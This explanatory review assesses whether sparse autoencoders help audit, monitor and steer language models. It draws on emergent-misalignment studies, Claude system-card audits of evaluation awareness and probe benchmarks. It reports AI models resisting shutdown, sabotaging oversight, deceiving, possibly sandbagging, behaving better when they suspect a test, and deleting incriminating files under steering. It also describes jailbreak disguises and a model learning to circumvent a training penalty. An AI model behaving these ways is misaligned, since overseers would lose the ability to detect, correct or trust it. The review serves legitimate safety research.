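OpenAI's best-known audit result built on a finding by Betley and colleagues. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further) to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions, paired with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

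To find out why such narrow training had such broad effects, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and measured how much each latent's average activity had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the most promising increases.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, to see which ones made it misbehave, and steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten latents stood out.
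4. They read the texts on which these ten were most active.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

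This work strongly confirms a suspected problem. Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in the latent's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

The more interesting result for auditors comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained on mixtures of good and bad data. Models trained on health advice gave misaligned answers once 25% of the advice was wrong, and models trained on code did so once 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona latent had already risen substantially at 5%, when the models still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on that test and had a raised toxic persona latent, and in other tests, this kind of training increased deception and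 sabotage of oversight.

In both cases the latent was raised when the standard test showed nothing wrong. The coding model is the better evidence because other tests found that it did misbehave. For the models trained on 5% bad data, a raised latent might reflect hidden misalignment or only exposure to some bad advice. Misbehaviour did appear at higher percentages of bad data, but in different models.

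An auditor would also need to know which of the 2.1 million latents to watch. Wang and colleagues had picked theirs by studying models that were already misbehaving, so they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, and a person can read 100 descriptions in an afternoon. However, the steering step still needed questions that bring out the bad behaviour.

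Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and another model could recognise it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the original model still suited the fine-tuned one. It was also narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely to be among the largest.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives a better idea of how much sorting such an audit takes. Researchers fine-tuned several models in several subjects, and between 17% and 35% of the resulting answers were misaligned. They then examined by hand the top 200 latents with the largest rises and falls in activation. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But the same meaningful groups appeared in every model. Latents for jailbreaks,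 sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had become more active, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had become less active. The persona result therefore extends beyond GPT-4o, and an auditor can find it by reading through many irrelevant latents.

It is less clear whether the auditor needs an SAE for this. Wang and colleagues said they had made faster progress with one than with simpler ways of studying activations. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it sometimes described the persona in its written reasoning, mentioning a "bad boy" persona in one example and names such as "AntiGPT" in others. Anyone reading that text would have had the main hypothesis without an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also lists studies that reached similar conclusions by other methods.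 One found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space, and another found that different narrow tasks change overlapping parts of a model's parameters.

In the same paper, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) added a mild training penalty on misalignment latents, but the model had learned to circumvent it by the second pass through the data. A latent that a developer trains against may therefore stop being useful as evidence.

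### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Wang and colleagues studied models they had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from late 2025, describes an audit of a model the company was about to release. Anthropic believed this was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

As part of the audit, the team ran an open-ended search for changes in the model. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot saved partway through post-training, checked that it worked about equally well on other snapshots, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On tests of misaligned behaviour, the ten latents whose activation had increased most included several for fake or fictional content. One responded to false statements and fabricated terms, one to fiction, and one to machine-generated text. A fourth responded to writing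 about AI safety and the online community around it, where people discuss tests of this kind.

This suggested that Claude increasingly represented the tests as artificial. The rise was clearest in the "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting opportunity to do something wrong. In those tests, the team measured the latents only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't have come from Claude's own remarks about being tested.

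Both the SAE and Claude's own text gave Anthropic reason for concern. Anthropic had noticed that Claude was writing more and more often that it thought it was in a test. But nobody could tell from the text whether Claude's good behaviour depended on this belief, including in runs where Claude didn't express it.

To find out, the team steered Claude away from 14 directions related to testing and fiction. Ten came from the SAE, and the other four were contrastive vectors, which take seconds to compute. The team made each contrastive vector by subtracting the activations for one sentence, such as "The following is a real scenario", from the activations for its opposite.

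| Test | Runs in which Claude said it was being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The honeypot result is the most convincing, because steering away from ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. The sabotage result is much weaker because it rests on one or a few cases in 50 prompts, which could easily be chance. Even in the honeypots, most directions produced misaligned actions at rates of 5% or less, and with the worst direction Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%.

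Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Two latents whose activation had fallen during training supported the view that some of the improvement had another cause. One responded to mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas, and the other to jailbreaks about misaligned AIs.

The team also checked whether the latents predicted misalignment without steering. On 1,000 runs of an earlier snapshot, the four original latents did so only slightly better than chance, even among runs where Claude had not mentioned testing. This makes it unlikely that evaluation awareness was the main reason Claude behaved well in some runs and not in others. Steering may also have simply damaged Claude's reasoning. Anthropic considered this possible in at least one transcript, where Claude deleted incriminating files without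 discussing whether it should.

The audit depended only partly on the SAE. Contrastive vectors did about as well as SAE latents in the steering experiments. In longer simulated conversations, the directions that brought out several kinds of bad behaviour at once included one SAE latent and one contrastive vector. The file deletion also came from a contrastive vector. The SAE did add an open search, which pointed to fake and fictional content without anyone having to suggest it. This was useful, though Claude's own remarks would have led most auditors to the same idea.

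### What later Claude models add

Because of the findings on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training process for Claude Opus 4.5 that it suspected of making evaluation awareness worse, including the honeypot-like exercises. This was only partly successful. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but steering against evaluation awareness made its behaviour only slightly worse, in a few settings. Anthropic warned that the directions and tests differed somewhat between the two models. In some tests, steering with random latents changed behaviour by a similar amount, so part of the remaining effect probably comes from steering itself.

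This is the clearest case of an SAE finding influencing a developer's actions, although Claude's written remarks and the contrastive vectors supported the same conclusion. Anthropic did not treat the results as a reason to hold back either model.

The Opus 4.5 audit also used an SAE to explain an incident. An automated auditor had given fake search results to an early snapshot of the model. The results, which the user could not see, reported that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team during a scandal. Claude ignored them and cheerfully told the user that interpretability research was making progress.

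This looked like deception. Anthropic examined it with an SAE of about 3 million latents. A latent related to prompt injections (instructions or false information slipped into a model's input to manipulate it) was active on the search results. Before Claude answered, latents for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active. As the answer went on, a latent for fake explanations also became active. The most natural reading is that Claude had recognised the results as a trick and ignored them, as its training encouraged, while also representing its silence as a kind of concealment.

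The team then checked these latents on a random sample of reinforcement learning transcripts and found the same pattern in a number of them. In one, Claude had ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters. The SAE had helped the team get from a single odd incident to a wider habit that Anthropic thought worth studying further. This habit would have been hard to search for by reading text alone, because the interesting part is what Claude left out.

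But another method gave much the same explanation of the original incident. The team had the model continue the transcript in the user's voice, or write an analysis of it as if for a web page. This can draw out assessments that the assistant itself doesn't offer. One simulated user said that the search results were a test. Of 30 sampled analyses, 12 mentioned that the answer could count as uncooperative or deceptive. This kind of sampling needs no dictionary, and the auditing-game paper had already discussed it.

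The card also shows how a latent can mislead. Anthropic found that a latent that responds to fraud and false identities was active when a user asked Claude to play a human character in harmless customer-service practice. Claude may have been considering whether the roleplay was deceptive, or it may have represented the roleplay as deception, and the latent's activity alone could not show which. Templeton and colleagues had warned against reading too much into latents like this one.

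For Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors had a better way to choose which latents to investigate. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's output. A latent can be very active without affecting the output, so this method should lead auditors to fewer irrelevant latents than ranking them by how much their activity rose. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Labels like these are strong leads, but they need checking, just as the fraud latent in Opus 4.5 did.

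Anthropic also drew on interpretability in its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5. By then, however, "interpretability" could mean several things besides SAEs.

### Methods that compete for the same work

Auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a way to compare snapshots without a dictionary. It works on logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{final}} - z_{\text{earlier}})$$

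Here $z$ stands for the logits of the final or the earlier model, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose the earlier model would begin an answer with a remark about being tested 0.1% of the time, and the final model 1% of the time. An auditor who read 50 answers from each would probably not see the remark from either model. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model would make it about 9% of the time, and the auditor would probably see it several times. Anthropic found that this amplification made Claude mention testing more often and earlier. It also brought out a bluntness towards users that could become rude if training went too far.

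Amplification makes a rare behaviour common, so the auditor only has to read the results. It can't explain what inside the model produces the behaviour, and it needs an earlier model for comparison.

By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying SAE latents alongside attribution graphs and activation oracles. An attribution graph shows which internal units contributed to a particular output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An auditor can question it directly instead of looking up hundreds of latents and their labels, but a fluent answer may be wrong, and there is no list of active units to check it against.

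The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is the most direct competitor. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either now or later:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J\,\mathbf{h})\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation at some layer. The matrix $J$ records how a small change in each number of $\mathbf{h}$ would change each number in the model's last layer, averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts. After a rescaling step, $W_U$ converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The averaging is important because a matrix computed from a single prompt would mix what the model is generally disposed to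 output with what it is outputting at that moment.

The lens outputs words, so auditors don't have to train a dictionary or write labels. When researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment tests, it produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", much like the labels of the SAE latents Anthropic had found in the same model. Removing these representations could again bring out bad behaviour. The lens also showed Claude treating suspicious search results as a prompt injection. The agreement between the lens and the SAEs makes the earlier SAE findings more credible, but it also means auditors could have reached them without an SAE.

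The team also tried the lens on deliberately misaligned models, and it surfaced words that would help an auditor see where to look next. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it in training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports limits of the lens. In its basic form, the lens covers only single-token concepts. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and it cannot read most of the features a model represents. An SAE can in principle have a latent for something that the model uses but is never poised to put into words, so there is still a reason to keep both.

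Some safety investigations don't need these techniques. In July 2025 Neel Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin how his team at Google DeepMind had investigated a model that resisted being shut down. They began by reading its written reasoning, in which it concluded that a shutdown would stop it from finishing the maths problems the user had assigned. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the model stopped resisting entirely. They ended the project there, which Nanda called slightly embarrassing for the fancier techniques.

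That is a complete audit of a suspected problem, with a causal test, and it needed no access to activations. It worked because the model wrote down its reasons, a convenience Nanda thought was very fragile. Auditors can't always count on it, since steering Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness also changed its behaviour in a case where it had written nothing about being tested.

### Why finding nothing proves little

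Suppose an auditor starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. To catch it with an SAE, the dictionary must have a latent for it, the test prompts must activate that latent, the latent must rank high enough for somebody to look at it, and its label must reveal what it is. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the audit catches only about 41% of hidden objectives. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the model has one after the audit finds nothing is:

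$$\frac{0.10\times 0.59}{0.10\times 0.59+0.90}\approx 6\%$$

The auditor has learned only a little. If each step worked 95% of the time, the chance that the model has a hidden objective would fall to about 2%. That would be useful reassurance for many purposes, but a poor basis for saying that a very capable model has no such objective.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. There are reasons to worry about every step. Dictionaries lack concepts that their models clearly use, and a model that looks honest may have no plan to deceive until it gets the opportunity. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, many of the latents that had risen most were for colons, file formats and fragments of words, so a subtle change could easily have ranked far below the top ten. An automated system wrote most of the labels.

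Comparing snapshots makes the audit smaller, because the auditor reviews only what changed. But a dictionary trained on one snapshot may have no latent for something the model learned later. Anthropic sensibly checked that the average reconstruction error stayed stable between snapshots, though an average can stay stable even if the SAE misses one rare and important new feature. Wang and colleagues expected that longer and broader training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

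Steering has a similar limit. To check whether Claude Opus 4.5 was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on a test of practical biology knowledge, Anthropic steered it against directions for evaluation awareness and refusal. The scores did not change significantly. This is decent evidence against sandbagging that depends on those directions, but a model that underperformed for another reason, or represented its reason in other directions, could have produced the same result.

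The companies have been cautious in their claims. Anthropic found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that changed in Sonnet 4.5, but it called the experiments "far from airtight" and wrote that it could not conclusively rule out strategic deception. It described the sandbagging work as preliminary. Wang and colleagues hoped for an "early warning system", which is much weaker than a guarantee. Nanda went further in his interview with Wiblin and argued that people shouldn't expect any field of safety research to show that a model isn't deceptive. He thought that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would already be incredibly helpful as one of several imperfect safeguards. Wiblin gave the same reason for doubt as the sceptics of 2023, that the danger could lie in whatever part of the model nobody understands.

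### The grades

The weak audit claim is met. Anthropic used SAE latents in audits of models it went on to release, and the results changed how it interpreted its tests and, together with other evidence, how it trained the next model. This is real progress in about a year and a half, since in 2024 Templeton and colleagues could not show that any of their latents were useful for safety.

The grade doesn't require SAEs to be the only method that works, and they rarely were. Segerie had predicted that if a company discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would contribute more than interpretability. The Claude audits mostly fit his view, because the models' written remarks or behaviour usually gave the first clue and simpler methods largely reproduced the explanation. The best evidence against his view is OpenAI's coding model, where the toxic persona latent's activation was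 raised but the main behavioural test found nothing. These cases come from two companies and don't show how much OpenAI or Google DeepMind relies on SAEs to audit its current flagship models.

The strong claim is not met, because no audit described here showed that a model lacked a dangerous property, and Anthropic explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. If researchers ran more auditing games with many kinds of planted problems and reported every failure, auditors could replace the invented percentages above with measured ones, at least for problems that resemble the planted ones. A developer could then attach a probability to a clean result, although a model that developed a problem by itself might hide it in ways that nobody had thought to plant.

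## Grading the claim that features would allow monitoring and steering

Unlike an auditor, who can spend days on one strange latent, a monitor has to judge every conversation while people are using the model. Steering has to change the model's answers without making them worse. Developers can already flag bad requests with a linear probe, and change a model's behaviour by writing an instruction or training the model a little further. The claim therefore has a weak version, that latents can do these jobs, and a strong version, that they do them better than these existing methods.

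### Why the comparison with baselines became the test

Researchers have no list of true features to check latents against. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it had tried to evaluate SAEs without one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already let people do something new. The team looked for a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability, that others cared about, and that had good existing methods to compare against. It would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to matching those methods while working in a clearly different way.

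A high score for detecting concepts may not be strong evidence that SAE latents capture them if a simpler method scores about as well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different methods detect a concept in a passage of text. It used AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. SAEs scored 0.917 when the team used labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept. A classifier that only counted words, and used no information from inside the model, scored 0.914.

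Steering has the same problem. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge latent held at a very high value. It brought up the bridge whatever people asked about. This was an achievement because the team had found the latent without labelled data and could use it to control a production model. But a one-line instruction can also make a model talk about a bridge, and the demonstration couldn't show which method works better or does less damage.

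*Evaluating Feature Steering*, an Anthropic case study from October 2024, examined steering as a way to reduce social biases. Wu and colleagues cite it among several studies which found that the more strongly researchers steer a latent, the worse the model gets at other things.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

For their own test, Smith and colleagues measured how well each method detects prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They were mainly interested in unfamiliar prompts, since a monitor trained on today's jailbreaks will have to detect new ones. They expected SAEs to do well at this. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less able to do so.

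The team trained its probes on Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful ones from a benchmark called HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. It disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, and placed some alarming text inside harmless tasks, using different disguises for training and testing:

| Disguise | Used in training | Used only in the test on unfamiliar prompts |
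|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks around harmful requests | Three role-playing prompts and a string of odd characters found by an algorithm | An "evil confidant" role and a prompt by a well-known jailbreaker |
| Harmless tasks around alarming text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

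The team suspected that its SAEs had missed features specific to chat, so it trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap. It also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

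The setup put SAEs at some disadvantage. While inspecting latents, the team found one that responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless training examples contained questions. It removed this and similar giveaways from the data, which helped the linear probe too. The task was also so easy for a linear probe that other methods could at best match it. The study is good evidence that SAEs fell short on this task, but it could not have revealed an advantage that appears only on harder tasks.

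After this and similar work by others, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority. It said the probing results alone would not have changed its direction. Other groups had found that SAEs lagged behind alternatives at steering and at removing dangerous knowledge from models, and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived. The team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but it kept them as a tool and warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

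### A search for conditions that favour latents

Detecting harmful intent might have suited linear probes unusually well, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets. Each contains texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The study is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

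The team started with a "quiver" of five ordinary methods, from logistic regression (a standard linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the quiver and checked whether the test results improved. They chose methods on validation data because anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will find some that win by luck. The team nearly made this mistake when SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. The advantage disappeared once they had to choose a method without looking at the test scores.

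With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. The team had not expected SAEs to help much under such good conditions, so it designed four harder ones:

| Condition | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive |
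| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translated text, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures |

SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. In one failure on shifted data, a latent with a label about living rooms scored 0.99 at spotting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the team translated the sentences into French. The score fell because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which nobody could have guessed from the label.

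SAEs looked better when a probe could use the whole prompt. In tests on detecting misuse of biology, Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and using the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, though the baselines still used only the last token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when the team built a better baseline that used one learned direction to weight the tokens and another to classify their content.

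In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs "initially tricked" them, and the advantage disappeared when they worked hard on a baseline. They said they had really wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result more believable. A commenter objected that they had probed the same layer for every dataset, although a concept may have its own feature only in some other layer. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weak clues, which a probe with few latents can't do. The reply was that this was a fair point in principle but probably didn't make a big difference.

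Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) ran eight kinds of evaluation on more than 200 SAEs. Designs that improved reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the other measures.

Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, were an exception in a March 2025 update. They did best on five of the eight measures despite slightly worse reconstruction. They also show less absorption, so targeting a known fault seems more useful than targeting reconstruction error. But SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, and the best SAE may still do worse than a probe.

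### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

For steering, the main comparison is AxBench. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took the concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so in theory there was a latent for every one. The methods that need training received 144 examples per concept. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

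$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 2 points on the three parts scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any part makes the overall score zero. An answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question would therefore score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
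| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. SAE latents also steered less well than difference in means, a contrastive vector averaged over the training examples. They steered better than the linear probe, even though the probe was one of the best detectors, so a direction that separates examples well can evidently be poor for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the latents made detection much better but didn't improve steering.

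Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is discouraging for steering frontier models with latents.

The best defence of the SAEs is that their labels were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent is mislabelled, steering with it will produce the wrong concept, and the latent will score low because of the labelling mistake.

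### The reply from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this excuse and offered a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with ones based on human tags:

1. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".
2. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and how well this predicted each tag.
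3. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.
4. They steered the model with these latents, choosing a separate strength for each.

Steering scores rose well above the SAE scores in AxBench. On several forums they roughly matched the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues reported, though they were still below prompting. Random latents with their old labels scored about the same as in AxBench, so a more lenient test doesn't explain the improvement.

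It is less clear which change was responsible. Jørgensen and Hansen believed that AxBench had used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Better labels can't be the whole explanation, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from picking good latents. Leaving out the check on a latent's effect on the output made only a modest difference.

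The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which tested 500 varied concepts, and compared it with latents they had selected for common topics. Prompting also did better on their topics than on the AxBench concepts, probably because the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret. LoRA and difference in means might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun them. A developer usually can't pick the 50 concepts that an SAE happens to represent well. Anyone with enough tagged posts to label a latent could also use them to compute a difference in means without an SAE.

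Jørgensen and Hansen were modest about practical uses, describing steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They also suggested that comparing steering with prompting can be unfair, because models are trained to follow prompts. That would be a good reason to ignore prompting in a study of what latents represent, but a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour should use whatever works. Steering might still have an advantage when users try to talk a model out of its instructions, but AxBench doesn't settle this because it used ordinary requests.

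### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Early hopes for steering depended on the assumption that if people can understand a latent, they can also use it to steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three small language models. They scored each SAE for interpretability with an automated method and for steering with the AxBench procedure, then compared the two rankings.

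Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was about 0.30 between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability therefore helps a little in choosing an SAE for steering, but a developer who relied on it would often pick the wrong one.

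The team then chose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier way of choosing latents. But when the team compared SAEs using only these latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared. For now, this weakens the case for steering with SAEs, because readable directions were supposed to be their advantage over a vector computed from examples. A better measure of interpretability might show a stronger link, since automated interpretability scores can be high even for random networks.

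### Where latents did something useful

SAEs have done best on tasks where people lack the labelled data that a baseline needs. In one study, researchers used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With few labelled examples, this worked better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues accepted the result but called such cases niche, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE probably learns easily.

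In a more ambitious example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Sam Marks and others, removed an unwanted cue from a classifier. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will learn gender as well as profession. The usual remedy is to collect biographies of female professors and male nurses, but these may not be available. Instead, a person read the labels of the latents that the classifier relied on and switched off those related to gender. This method requires the person to know that gender is the problem, but nobody has to label any data by gender.

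Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test for SAEs by automating the choice of latents and using biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy at identifying the profession, before and after switching off the latents, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 85% and the ideal is 90%, the score is 0.83. The automated version uses gender labels to find the latents, so it tests how cleanly an SAE separates gender from profession, but not whether a person could find those latents without labels.

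Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and this needs neither an SAE nor labelled data. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that his method would work on harder cases. He still defended the basic idea, arguing that there is no list of words to delete for a cue like "the user seems to want a flattering answer". He knew of only one other type of method that could work under the same conditions. This is a good argument for trying harder cases, but it is not yet evidence that latents succeed at them.

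SAEs have also helped researchers form hypotheses about data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. In another dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that AI-written text ended with a full stop more often than human-written text, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about writing style.

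The team also found both problems with ordinary probes, by looking at the text to which the probes responded most. But the single grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the sentences with wrong labels. The team found SAEs much more convenient, because websites already provide labels and examples for millions of latents. An SAE can also list several clues separately, while a probe might hide one that is only the second or third most important.

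SAEs should also be compared with other methods as a source of hypotheses about models. One participant in the online discussion of Google DeepMind's results likened SAEs to clustering, which groups similar data without labels and often suggests something worth checking. He doubted that SAEs were better at this than methods that study only a model's inputs and outputs, which don't require training a large dictionary first. A fair test would give two teams the same puzzling behaviour to explain and the same amount of time, but let only one use SAEs.

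### What the probing results say about SAEs

Marks and Nanda disagreed publicly about how to interpret the failure on harmful intent. Nanda said that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might have failed. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the problem is with a general hope about interpretability rather than with SAEs.

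A small calculation supports him. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 100 independent features that matter equally, and a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents would then have a correlation of only √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the full sum. An ordinary probe can use all 100 features, so it would do better even though the SAE is perfect. Another commenter added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An SAE that captured the model's concept faithfully would then score lower, so predicting whether the model will refuse a request might be a better test.

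But some of Google DeepMind's results count against SAEs specifically. A perfect SAE would lose nothing in reconstruction, so a linear probe trained on its output would do as well as one trained on the original activations. With the real SAEs, the probe scored up to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data also closed half the gap for single latents, so part of the failure came from these particular dictionaries. Marks's argument can therefore explain only part of the gap.

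Nanda also said that more than this one experiment had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and SAEs had other problems, such as absorption and missing features. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses should be easier to find. His argument is reasonable, but the attempts were not a random sample of possible uses. Marks thought researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing them, and Nanda agreed that the choice could be much better and asked for suggestions.

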